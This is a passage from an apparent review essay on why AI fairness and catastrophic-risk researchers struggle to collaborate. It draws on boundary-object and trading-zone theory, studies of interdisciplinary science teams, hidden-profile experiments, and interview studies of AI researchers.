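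Most of the museum's important participants, however, wanted to preserve California's nature, so it is not quite a case of cooperation without shared aims. Those who didn't want this, such as the trappers, took part for money. Star and Griesemer also admit a "managerial bias" in their account, because the archives hold much more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the collectors.

### What counts as a boundary object?

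As the concept of boundary objects became popular, many people applied it to anything that two groups interpret differently. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, objected that most people who used the concept had kept this "interpretive flexibility" and neglected the other two parts of the model. One is how an object fits its users' information and work needs. The other is the movement between a loose shared version of the object and more tailored ones. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* recounts Star's example of the flag. Star did not find it very interesting that people see different things in the flag. She thought the concept was more useful for studying the networks of people whose work is connected through it.

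Star had already answered the question of what is not a boundary object in a message to a mailing list, *Re: Boundary object* (1997). She considered the concept most useful at a middle level of scale, for arrangements that last a reasonably long time. A sentence that someone says once is too small and brief, and world peace is too large. Taken together, her remarks give four criteria:

1. At least two groups use the thing, and it means something different to each.
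2. It meets a specific need in each group's work, so that each would have to change what it does if the thing disappeared.
3. The groups share a loose version, keep more detailed versions for themselves, and move between them.
4. The arrangement is of moderate scale and lasts long enough to become part of how the groups work.

Star did not write this checklist, and she preferred to judge the concept by where it was useful rather than by essential qualities. But without some such test, almost any ambiguous word would qualify as a boundary object. Grinnell's specimens meet all four criteria. The 2023 pause letter meets only the first, since each community read it differently but neither needed it for research or kept its own working version. The word "alignment" also does badly, since two people can use it for years without either relying on the other's meaning. A reward model or a benchmark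 could qualify if both groups' research depended on it.

A shared object can also stop working across groups. Star, quoted by Moore, observed that administrators often try to control the movement between an object's loose and detailed versions and make the two equivalent. For example, if an AI company told all its researchers to use one official definition of "harm", it might get tidier reports but lose the looseness that had let different teams use the word.

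### Interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans looked at what people need to know to take part in a field that is not their own. Sociologists had made it harder to argue that scientists deserve trust because they have special access to the truth, and in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans asked why anyone should then value scientists' advice. They answered that expertise is real and that sociologists should study who has it and what kind they have.

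The central type of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* is contributory expertise. A 2008 review of the book in American Scientist describes this as enough skill and unspoken know-how to participate fully in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is the ability to speak a field's language fluently without being able to do its research. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time, and textbooks are not enough. Harry Collins, who co-wrote the book, developed the idea during his long study of physicists who look for gravitational waves. An outsider passes his test for interactional expertise, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, if practitioners cannot tell the outsider's answers from a colleague's on questions that involve no calculation or laboratory work.

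A fairness researcher with this ability could discuss reward hacking with the people who study it, notice when a proposal misses the point, and explain an objection in terms they would accept as informed. She would not have to train a model herself. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) see the concept as a way to give new voices a role in specialist communities, which would fit fairness researchers' interest in participation.

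Excluding mathematics looks like a weakness here. A physicist argued in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* that Collins and Evans misunderstand how much mathematics even experimenters use, and that sociologists may overstate the importance of interaction because they study it. Much of the argument about AI systems is also mathematical, so someone who can talk well about a fairness metric but can't work through its definition may miss the step where the disagreement lies. *On interactional expertise* objects instead that Collins stretches the category to put activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, which could make the category less valuable.

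### When one language displaces the other

Collins, Evans and Gorman, in *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise* (2007), classified trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly or under coercion, and by whether they merge into one culture or stay distinct. They argued that growing into a new field is only one possibility, though Galison's examples can give the impression that good trading zones do so.

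| | Groups stay distinct | Groups merge |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaborative** | *Fractionated*: groups connect through boundary objects or through people with interactional expertise | *Inter-language*: groups develop a new shared language, as in biochemistry |
| **Coercive** | *Enforced*: one group makes the other do the work without much mutual understanding, as with galley slaves | *Subversive*: one group's language displaces the other's |

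The museum belongs in the top-left box. The radar laboratory is harder to place because its groups developed a common language but the war had forced them together. Cases can presumably also move between boxes as money and authority change hands.

The subversive type is the one to watch for in AI research, and it can develop without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a laboratory hires five fairness researchers into a safety team of a hundred and asks them to report every finding as a score, because it bases its release decisions on scores. Findings that don't fit a score, such as the objection that the people affected had no say, gradually drop out of the reports. After a few years, everyone on the team uses the same language and meetings run smoothly. The reverse could happen if a funder or conference accepted work on catastrophic risk only when it was described in terms of social justice.

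### Objections to the three theories

Unequal groups can still influence each other through what Galison calls "trade". In his example, the theoretical physicists had much more prestige than the radio engineers and controlled the radar programme, yet the engineers' way of calculating ended up in some of the purest physics of the century. He suggests that the weaker group in such exchanges often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. The stronger group may still benefit more, since Schwinger, one of the theorists, got the Nobel Prize.

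Star and Griesemer list coercion, silencing and the "imperialist imposition of representations" as alternatives to boundary objects, and in a footnote they thank a referee for pointing out the limits of a model built on cooperation. They also claim that protocols which merely impose one group's vision are sure to fail. This seems too optimistic, because many unpopular forms have stayed in use for decades. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, Isto Huvila studied archaeological reports and argued that creating a boundary object is always to some degree an exercise of dominance. If Huvila is right, it is useful to ask who designed a shared dataset or form and who had to adapt to it.

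Critics can also complain that the concepts are vague enough to fit anything. Star's criteria help with boundary objects, and Galison says the term "trading zone" is useful only where each group has a reasonably stable set of practices, values and meanings that go together. Collins, Evans and Gorman add that the groups should have serious trouble communicating, since otherwise they are simply trading. Two machine-learning researchers, one working on bias and the other on deception by models, may have had the same training and use the same software. They do not need a pidgin, and if they never work together, the reason is probably something other than a language barrier. The theory fits better when one of them is a legal scholar or a sociologist.

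Boundary objects also don't explain how cooperation starts. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) notes that the usual examples, such as forms and maps, already have a standard structure, and asks how groups without one begin. Grinnell could write his own standards because he was the director and Alexander was paying. *Life in the Trading Zone* (2006) offers a partial answer from a study of an interactive marketing company, where work changed too quickly for settled standards. Staff from different professional communities coordinated by making their work visible and understandable to one another and revising it as they went. But they shared an employer, which fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers usually don't.

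Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the main cases are all successes. The radar sets worked and the museum still exists. Such cases can show how groups cooperated, but not whether their methods made the cooperation succeed, because failed collaborations may have used the same methods. Galison mentions pidgins that died but doesn't compare them closely with those that survived, and he says it would be valuable to understand why some disputes advance through limited trading zones while others do not. These theories therefore describe ways cooperation can happen, but statistics on teams are better evidence of how often it does.

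### What if the groups also disagree about values?

Trading-zone theory predicts that people with opposed values can still cooperate on a limited matter if each side gets something it wants. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in the Florida Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had values that Galison calls irreconcilable, and some of their early meetings "exploded". They still found a way to negotiate a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without giving up their values. Of Galison's cases, this is the closest to the divide between AI fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers, and it suggests starting joint work with something small and specific.

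The prediction depends on neither side minding how the other uses what it gets from the exchange. A string theorist has no reason to object to what a mathematician does with a number. But suppose a catastrophic-risk team wants to use a fairness researcher's audit method to help show that a new model is safe to release. If she thinks the company should not be building such models, she will object to that use, and an agreement that leaves it out will not satisfy her. The theory works best for exchanges whose later uses both sides can accept, and there may be fewer of these in AI than in physics.

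According to boundary-object theory, the groups could share records and methods for different purposes, as long as they agree on how to do the work. That was fairly easy with mice, because a collector's opinion of evolution made no difference to where he had caught one. It is harder with harm to people. A shared form for recording bad chatbot answers might have a box for the social group of the person affected, or for how dangerous the same behaviour would be in a more capable system. Choosing the boxes involves judging which harms matter, so the groups would end up arguing about values while designing the form. Keeping both boxes is one way round this, but it would make more work for everyone who fills in the form.

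The prediction for interactional expertise is more modest. People fluent in the other side's language should reduce the part of the conflict that comes from misunderstanding, which may be a fair amount, given how few AI experts in the survey had heard of instrumental convergence. Fluency gives them no special power to resolve the rest of the conflict. A critic who learns the other side's language may come to agree with that side, or may just criticize it more accurately, which would still be an improvement. But the learning takes a long time, and if only one side does it, that side puts in most of the effort.

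The typology by Collins, Evans and Gorman implies that two groups who both keep their values will most likely stay distinct and work together through a few shared objects and a few people fluent in both fields. A full merger would mean that one or both groups had changed their minds, or that one could no longer insist on its values. These two kinds of merger can look the same from outside, since both produce papers with authors from both communities and one vocabulary. To tell them apart, a reader would have to check whether the papers still address the questions each group brought to the project.

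## What do studies of science teams show about when joint projects succeed?

Galison's radar laboratory and Grinnell's museum both succeeded, so they cannot show how often joint research fails. Studies of funded projects are better evidence, because a research agency has a list of every project it paid for, including those that achieved little. These studies suggest that spreading a project across universities harms it more reliably than mixing disciplines does, and that teams achieve more when they put more effort into organising their work. Almost all of this evidence is correlational, though, and researchers have tested few of the usual remedies on real science teams.

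### Disciplines, universities and coordination costs

In 2005 Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler published a study of 62 collaborations that a US National Science Foundation programme had supported in 1998 and 1999. They compared the number of disciplines and universities among each project's principal investigators (the scientists formally in charge) with how well the team coordinated and what it achieved. Projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, but projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with fewer (abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*).

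Cummings and Kiesler attribute the difference to coordination costs, the time and effort a group spends organising joint work rather than doing it. Two researchers on the same corridor can settle how to label a batch of data in five minutes. At different universities, they have to write emails and schedule a call, and they may discover a month later that they meant different things by "harmful". Earlier studies listed in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) found that separated colleagues chat less, have less common ground and know less about what the others are doing. They also found that these colleagues have more delays and misunderstandings and are more distracted by local demands.

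Joint work is harder when institutions have different norms, as well as when they are far apart. Cummings also studied these differences, such as which journals count as the best, how much first authorship matters, and whether promotion depends on work within one discipline. They would probably be large in a joint AI project. A fairness researcher in a law school may need a law review article to get tenure, while a catastrophic-risk researcher at a non-profit may want to post the result on a forum next week.

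Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, did a similar study of 491 projects, with outcomes that included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Two kinds of coordination, dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge between investigators, predicted these outcomes especially well. As in the earlier study, projects with more universities had fewer good outcomes, and they also coordinated less, although they presumably needed to coordinate more.

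Cummings and Kiesler then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether one factor could be affecting another through a third. They found that too little coordination accounted for the worse results of multi-university projects. If that is right, projects that coordinate equally well should have similar results however many universities are involved, and a team could overcome the problem by coordinating better.

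The analysis cannot prove that coordination helps projects succeed, because nobody assigned some teams to coordinate and others not to. Exciting early results give a project's members a reason to keep talking, so success may also lead to coordination. Funding decisions may have skewed the results too. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), the predecessor of the 2025 National Academies report, cites Cummings and Kiesler for the possibility that reviewers favour proposals with many institutions regardless of scientific merit. If so, some weak multi-university proposals would have won funding and then disappointed however well their members coordinated.

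The reassuring result about disciplines also comes from only 62 projects, so a moderate harm could easily have gone unnoticed. The scientists had chosen one another and written a successful proposal together, so they already agreed on a problem worth funding. Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers who got that far would probably do reasonably well too, but there are few of them, and the result is weak evidence about what happens when a funder or company puts unwilling people in the same team.

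### Why small teams and old colleagues have an advantage

Coordination gets harder as a team grows because the number of relationships rises faster than the number of people. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has 6 pairs and a team of twelve has 66. Most pairs don't need to talk every week, but any pair can misunderstand each other, and misunderstandings are probably more common between people from different disciplines.

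Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues studied 549 research groups in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*. They measured each group's publications and citations before its project began and again five to nine years later, which helps separate the project's effect from how productive the scientists already were. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less in groups that spanned more disciplines or more institutions. The researchers suggest that diversity may be more useful in smaller, more cohesive groups.

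This result can be reconciled with the 2005 study, in which extra disciplines did no harm, because an extra discipline may do little harm in a team of four but much more in a team of twenty. The 2005 study also relied on the good outcomes that projects reported, while the later one counted papers and citations, and a project can teach its members a lot without increasing either. The later study should carry more weight because it is larger and has a before-and-after measure. It gives some reason to start a joint AI project with a handful of people, though it did not find that large mixed groups produce less than small ones.

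Team size also seems to affect where results are published. The University of Surrey press release *Bigger and more diverse isn't always better* (2023) describes an analysis of 1.4 million papers that found large teams often had more impact but struggled to get into top journals. The analysis included only finished papers, so it cannot show how many large teams never finished one.

People who have worked together before seem to find new joint projects easier. In 2008 Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators from their larger set of projects. According to the abstract that NESCent reproduces, a previous joint project predicted a stronger working tie in the current one and reduced the harm from distance and disciplinary differences. The finding about disciplines bears on the 2005 result because it implies that disciplinary differences strain relationships between individuals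 even where the project as a whole reports good outcomes.

The finding on experience may mean that working together teaches people how to cooperate, or that people who got on badly the first time didn't try again, leaving only the compatible pairs in the data. A small first project makes sense in either case, because two researchers would either learn to work together or find out, without losing much time, that they can't.

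### What integration costs a researcher

Counting the disciplines on a grant does not show whether anyone combined them. Members of a co-acting team do multidisciplinary work, each on a separate part. In a coordinated team, the parts depend on one another, so members must fit their work together. An integrated team combines its members' expertise throughout. All three would look the same in a count of disciplines, which may be another reason the 2005 study found no harm from having more disciplines.

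To estimate the cost of integration, someone has to measure it in the research itself. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of a study they published in 2017, did this for 854 scientists at 52 US research centres with ties to industry. They collected about 32,000 articles by these scientists and scored each one by the fields of the works in its reference list:

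score = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references that belong to field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar fields *i* and *j* are, from 0 to 1, judged by how often other papers cite them together. The sum runs over every pairing of fields, including each field with itself. An article that cites only one field scores 0. Suppose an article splits its references equally between two fields. If their similarity is 0.8, as it might be for two branches of engineering, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2(0.25 × 0.8) = 0.9, and the article scores 0.1. If their similarity is 0.1, the sum is 0.55 and the article scores 0.45. The score therefore depends on how different the fields are, not just on how many there are.

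*The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) reports that a scientist whose average interdisciplinarity score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer articles over a career, but received 6.2% more citations on average. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more hits and more flops. In the draft of the paper, Leahey and colleagues estimated that the effect on citations became slightly negative once they accounted for the citations that the missing articles would have attracted.

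The penalty applied only to work across distant fields. When Leahey and colleagues replaced their score with a plain count of the fields a scientist cited, they found that scientists who cited more fields published more articles. Scientists who wrote in several fields but kept each article within one of them were also more productive. So the penalty seems to come from combining distant ideas in the same piece of work, which integration requires. The penalty was smaller for repeat collaborators, in line with the 2008 study of pairs.

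Leahey and colleagues found little sign that journals cause the delay, though reviewers from one field may dislike work that draws on another. In two journals for which they had dates, covering 711 articles, time under review had no relation to an article's interdisciplinarity score. Among the same scientists' working papers, those later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest. This evidence is limited, since two journals may not be typical, but it suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone submits a manuscript.

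There is less evidence on what causes the delay. Leahey and colleagues had survey answers about 68 articles. Researchers who wrote the more interdisciplinary ones reported less clear communication and more trouble generating ideas, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Leahey and a colleague also interviewed 18 humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline after getting tenure. Of these, 89% mentioned the extra mental effort and 78% the extra time. One historian warned that a scholar who only skims another field may write something "obvious or banal or insulting" about it. Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers have each accused the other side of this, so they might want to set aside time to read each other's work.

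All of this evidence is correlational. Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist's more interdisciplinary years with their less interdisciplinary ones, so the result can't be explained by slower scientists choosing interdisciplinary work. But something else may have changed in those years, such as a move into a new subject that would have slowed the scientist anyway. The scientists were also older and more productive than average, and their articles date from 2005 or earlier.

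This measure doesn't fit the two AI communities well. A paper on reward models by two machine-learning researchers, one from each community, would cite mostly computer science and score low, so the study predicts little penalty. A paper by an alignment researcher and a sociologist of race would score much higher. If the study's results carry over, the penalty depends more on the disciplines involved than on whether the authors belong to rival camps, though an argument over values could add difficulties that reference lists don't show.

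Publishing one paper fewer would also probably harm a doctoral student looking for a job more than it would harm a tenured professor. In 2025, the National Academies committee recommended that universities change their promotion rules to give credit for different authorship roles and for publication in interdisciplinary journals. There may be a quicker remedy than changing these rules. Leahey reports that the penalty was smaller in fields that were becoming more interdisciplinary, perhaps because training and reviewing had begun to adapt.

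### Hidden profiles

A mixed team can also coordinate well, publish on time and still fail to use what its members know. Psychologists study this with an experiment called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus devised in the 1980s. A group has to choose between options, and each member gets a set of facts that everyone shares plus a few that nobody else has. Based on those facts alone, each member would favor a worse option, so the group can find the best one only by pooling what its members know.

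Imagine that three researchers have to choose one of two datasets for testing a chatbot, and that every advantage counts equally. They all know that dataset A is large, free and widely used, and that dataset B is recent. Only the fairness researcher knows that B's labellers came from many countries. Only the catastrophic-risk researcher knows that B's questions have not leaked into training data, and only the lawyer knows that B's licence lets them publish their results.

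| | Advantages everyone knows | Advantages only one person knows | Seen by each person | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dataset B | 1 | 3 (one each) | 2 | 4 |

Each researcher arrives at the meeting thinking that A wins by three to two, when in fact B wins by four to three. Ordinary conversation is unlikely to reveal this, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a probability *p* of mentioning any fact they know, and *n* people know it, the probability that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5, a fact that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 50% of the time. Everyone sees that B is ahead only if all three of B's private advantages come up, which happens 12.5% of the time.

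Real groups have a further handicap, because people who already agree have little reason to keep talking. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which applies the same experiment to company boards, summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues. They found that groups often failed to share what their members knew and tended to stay with the option that most members had preferred before the discussion. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

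Unlike the studies of funded projects, these are experiments, so they can show that the way information is spread across a group causes the bad decisions. They are less useful for predicting how science teams will do, because the experimenter designs the task so that the obvious answer is wrong, and a typical group has one short meeting to solve it. Scientists have months and usually know roughly what their colleagues specialise in, so the figure of eight times should not be applied to them. The basic mechanism probably does apply, which is troubling for a mixed AI team because its main purpose is to combine knowledge that only one side has. The risk would be greatest in a friendly meeting where everyone talks about the machine learning they have in common.

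The experiment also assumes that members agree about what counts as an advantage. A fairness researcher and a catastrophic-risk researcher might share every fact about the two datasets and still disagree, because one cares more about the labellers and the other about the leaked questions. Pooling information would at least show them why they disagree.

One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the option the group favours. In another experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the profile is harder to uncover. *Uncovering hidden profiles* recommends the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking. A team drawn from two communities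 with a history of public accusations should probably be careful with it, though research on disagreements about AI risk has also used other kinds of organised argument.

A gentler approach is to make sure people know who knows what. Psychologists call this shared knowledge a transactive memory system. The National Academies committee names it, along with cohesion and a shared understanding of the work, as one of three psychological states closely linked to whether teams achieve their goals. In the example, the chair could take about a minute at the start to say that one person knows about labelling, one about leaks and one about licences, and then ask each of them in turn.

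### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Guides to team science offer a lot of advice, most of it sensible. The National Academies committee organised its advice by project stage. It recommends that teams start by choosing members who suit the task and developing a shared language, then write a charter and plan the project. During the research, they should manage the work systematically and regularly review what went well and badly. When they pass on their results, they should work with the communities concerned and consider how far the findings generalise. The committee says only that these practices "offer the potential" to help, and that much of the evidence for such advice "remains anecdotal or correlational". Some practices have much better evidence than others.

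**Collaboration plans** are among the better-supported practices. A collaboration plan describes in writing how a team will work together, rather than what it will study. In 2015 the National Research Council recommended that funders require one with every proposal for team research. It described draft guidelines with ten headings, including the reasons for using a team, how members will communicate, who leads, how they will prevent and handle conflict, and what the budget allows for these activities. Reviewers normally judge a proposal on its science, so without a plan they have little basis for judging whether the team can work together.

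The case for planning rests largely on research about teams outside science. In a laboratory experiment that the National Research Council cites, Woolley and colleagues (2008) gave teams a problem in analysing evidence and varied both the members' expertise and whether the team planned how to combine its work. Teams with both expertise and planning did best. Expert teams that did no explicit planning performed worse than teams with less expertise, which suggests that hiring good people from both communities may not be enough. Mathieu and Rapp (2009) studied teams of business students and found that those with good charters tended to perform better. Neither study involved scientists on a project that lasted years.

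Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov found some kind of formal contract in two-thirds of the large multi-institution projects they examined. According to the National Research Council, many of these contracts covered only specific issues, such as who could announce results, or were written only when the project was nearly over. Announcing results is an important issue for an AI project. A fairness researcher who does not want a company to use her audit to justify releasing a model would need to settle that before she starts.

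The evidence for **meeting in person** is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the 2005 study of 62 collaborations, activities that brought distant researchers together slightly reduced the harm from involving several universities. The National Academies committee found little research on how office, home and hybrid work affect teams. It described a study by Gibbs and colleagues of more than 48,000 information technology staff at a company in India. When the staff moved from the office to their homes, they submitted as many ideas for improvements as before, but the ideas were worse on average. When the company moved to hybrid work, they submitted fewer. Gibbs and colleagues think the loss of chance conversations explains this. However, the changes came with a pandemic, and the results may not apply to scientists.

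Visits are probably still worthwhile for a small project, since they are cheap compared with salaries and some evidence supports them. If the budget is tight, leaders can instead follow the 2015 recommendations and give each site a fairly self-contained part of the work, which reduces coordination and the need for constant contact. But this also moves the team from integration towards co-acting. A team that wants one combined result can divide the tasks but has to keep sharing knowledge between sites. Dividing tasks and sharing knowledge were the two activities that best predicted outcomes in the study of 491 projects.

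**Structured dialogue** is the remedy best suited to disagreements about what research is for. In the Toolbox method, which scientists and philosophers at the University of Idaho developed in the 2000s, team members first rate how far they agree with statements about research, including one that value-neutral scientific research is possible. They then discuss their ratings, usually for an hour or two with a facilitator, and often rate the statements again afterwards. The aim is to find differences before they lead to a quarrel over a draft, not to reach agreement. For example, one colleague may think a claim needs a controlled experiment, while another would accept interviews with the people affected.

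Participants tend to say that these sessions helped them understand their colleagues, and the change in their ratings roughly shows whether their views changed. But most of the evidence consists of such reports, generally without a comparison group that spent the same two hours on something else. People may also say they understand one another better without producing better research. The method seems promising for AI teams because it takes only an afternoon and addresses the right kind of problem, but it probably won't settle whether a distant catastrophe deserves more attention than a present injustice.

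**Team training** has a strong record in other settings, but a 2025 National Academies report found its results in science inconclusive. The report repeats the 2015 committee's recommendation that universities adapt strategies that had improved teams elsewhere. Many universities have since set up courses, but these range from one hour to a whole semester and teach different skills. Some organisers count the grants participants later win and the papers they publish, which is a poor test because ambitious scientists may be more likely to attend. Other organisers do not evaluate their courses.

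Few of these remedies have been tested on science teams with a control group and a measure of the research itself. The National Research Council noted in 2015 that such comparisons were rare, and mentioned that Salazar and colleagues were then running an experiment on helping interdisciplinary teams integrate knowledge. Ten years later the National Academies committee was still asking for experiments on working teams. A funder with twenty small joint AI projects could run one. It could choose half of them at random to write a collaboration plan or hold a Toolbox session, then ask outside reviewers two years later which results either field could use. An experiment with twenty projects would detect only a large effect, but it would still provide better evidence about such teams than anyone has now.

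## Why do technical and social researchers in AI struggle to combine their work?

Grant records and citation counts can show that joint projects take extra effort, but not where the effort goes, so several research groups have interviewed people who build or study AI systems. In the newest of these studies, *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities and interviewed 17 of them. They concluded that the two communities stay apart because they have poor access to each other's knowledge and people, not because they disagree about what matters.

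This is hard to reconcile with the dispute over the pause letter. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people from both communities, and a researcher who thinks the other side's work is harmful would probably not attend. But the conclusion may well hold for people who would consider a joint project.

### What makes a research problem doable?

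Fujimura (1988), a sociologist, studied how the theory that normal genes called proto-oncogenes can turn into cancer-causing genes gained support. Its supporters offered it as a package with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it, and other laboratories and funding agencies adopted both together. However good the theory was, it would presumably have been harder to adopt without the techniques.

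In her work on cancer research, Fujimura also described a problem as "doable" when three levels of work line up. The first is the experiment, meaning the research tasks. The second is the laboratory, which supplies the staff, equipment and money. The third is the social world, which includes everyone else with a stake in the problem, such as other researchers, funders, companies and regulators. For example, a doctoral student in computer science might want to ask users whether they understand a model's explanations of its decisions. She has to design the interviews, find a supervisor with time to help, and work in a field that accepts user studies as evidence. If reviewers in her field would reject the paper, the problem is not doable for her, even if she interviews well.

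Articulation work is the planning, negotiating and adjusting that aligns the three levels. It includes the work of coordinating a team, but also work with outsiders, such as persuading a funder. Spare resources and a clear division of labour reduce it, while uncertainty adds to it. When researchers can't carry out the ideal version of a study, they often "tinker", making small local changes until something works.

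Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, used these ideas to ask why computer scientists who work on fairness do so little social research. In 2022 they interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe. Several wanted more social research in their field, but they spent their time writing proposals, keeping staff employed and reading the many new papers. One professor said, "The projects are just a funding tool." Laboratory heads often fitted projects to the people they already employed, which left few openings for anyone with a different background.

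These researchers could also do an easier kind of fairness research, rather like Fujimura's package. They could take a biased dataset, apply a fairness metric and get a number that other computer scientists would accept. A company could build the same metric into its system and might one day show the result to a regulator. Social research would have required new staff, unfamiliar methods and different places to publish.

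Some of the ten researchers improvised with social research methods. A professor in the Netherlands had his doctoral students carry out "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. The students had no formal training and stayed for several days, far less time than ethnographers normally spend getting to know a place. Another researcher wanted to know what users thought of an algorithm and asked his colleagues to stand in for them. The short visits were probably better than none, but computer scientists are a poor guide to how, say, a rejected loan applicant would see a bank's software.

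Fahimi and colleagues interviewed only ten people, whom they found through the directory of an EU-funded project that they also worked on. All ten were established computer scientists, and eight were men. The study therefore leaves out junior staff and the social scientists the interviewees might have worked with. None of the ten was chosen to represent catastrophic-risk research.

Together, the interview studies point to four kinds of failure: one method dominates, people who translate between groups get no credit, groups use the same terms differently without noticing, and they work to different deadlines.

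### One method dominates

This failure has the strongest evidence, because it comes from universities, companies and a survey. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 data scientists, designers, product managers and others from 17 companies. One product manager got engineers to take fairness seriously by scoring models from 1 to 10, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another relied on figures from fairness toolkits but admitted that the figures lost much of the nuance. Both had adopted the engineers' language to be heard, which is how one group's language can start to displace another's.

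Bo and colleagues measured the preference for technical methods more directly. They asked respondents to rate ways of studying four AI risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. They then estimated how far each group favoured the human methods. Adding up their estimates gives roughly the following advantage for human methods, in points on the rating scale:

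| Type of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Current, high risk (biased decisions) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Current, lower risk (loss of skills) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Future, high risk (human extinction) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Future, lower risk | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers rated human methods lower than their sociotechnical colleagues did, but they still preferred them for current, serious risks. They saw almost no advantage in human methods for extinction risk, which is understandable because user studies cannot be run on an event that has not happened. Collaborators from the two groups would probably find it easier to agree on human methods for a harm people already experience.

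The technical researchers also reported working across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did. The survey is better evidence of a divide between methods than between fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers, because "technical" also covers people who develop fairness metrics, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues read the difference as a sign of isolation in AI safety, which goes a little too far.

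Researchers can reasonably prefer technical methods. Several interviewees, not all of them technical, thought that existing experiments on how people use AI were badly designed. One of Fahimi and colleagues' ten interviewees, a professor in Belgium, argued that computer scientists should stick to statistical questions and leave "political ones" alone. This would divide the work clearly, but choosing which errors to count is already partly a political question.

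Cost is another obstacle. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Simply requiring researchers to include human participants could make things worse. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where a team adds a few participants to make a study look well grounded.

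### No one gets credit for translation

Deng and colleagues found that the work of connecting professions fell to whoever cared enough to do it. Designers ran workshops on what a fair product recommendation would be. Data scientists wrote guides to fairness metrics, and product managers added concrete examples to abstract company guidelines. A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions from colleagues, so she wrote a crash course in her spare time, which became standard training for new employees.

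Most of the companies did not count this work in annual staff evaluations. People who did it felt responsible for the whole team's conduct, and some colleagues walked out of meetings and left them to finish the work. The engineer who wrote the crash course was a woman of colour, and she felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should be a priority. She had given up her free time to create a training course for her employer, and she risked getting a reputation for preaching.

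Some people who lacked official support for fairness work added it to a company process that already had support. One data scientist's team had tried several times to get their company to adopt a fairness checklist. They then added their fairness questions to a privacy form that every product team had to complete before a launch. After that, colleagues elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last. It also requires a well-established privacy process, which small companies often lack.

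Everyone in this study had already worked on fairness, and most were at large companies, so it doesn't show how often translating between fields goes unrewarded elsewhere. The evidence from universities is less clear. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how much various barriers had affected their research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Harm to their careers averaged only 0.93. That counts against the idea that academic incentives are the main obstacle, although the question wasn't about translating between fields.

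Some students also had more difficulty than average. One doctoral student had an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and building more general AI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student, in a theoretical group, avoided studies involving people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

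### Terms differ and nobody notices

The main evidence here again comes from interviews by Deng and colleagues. One participant discovered that some co-workers had never heard of representational harms, which concern how a system portrays groups, such as by stereotyping them. A designer said discussions of fairness "went nowhere" because colleagues had not connected their own idea of fairness with what it meant to their users. Participants could only report misunderstandings that someone had noticed, so the problem may be more common than the interviews suggest.

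Researchers can also mean different things by "success". *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts rainfall very accurately, but only because it has overfitted to seasonal cycles in its training data. Machine-learning researchers may be satisfied with the model's score, while a climate scientist may conclude that it has learned little about rain. Such differences can remain even after a project is finished. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) cites a case study by Fletcher and Lyall of biomedical researchers and social scientists whose joint project looked successful but was "unsatisfactory", with a sense that the two sides spoke different languages.

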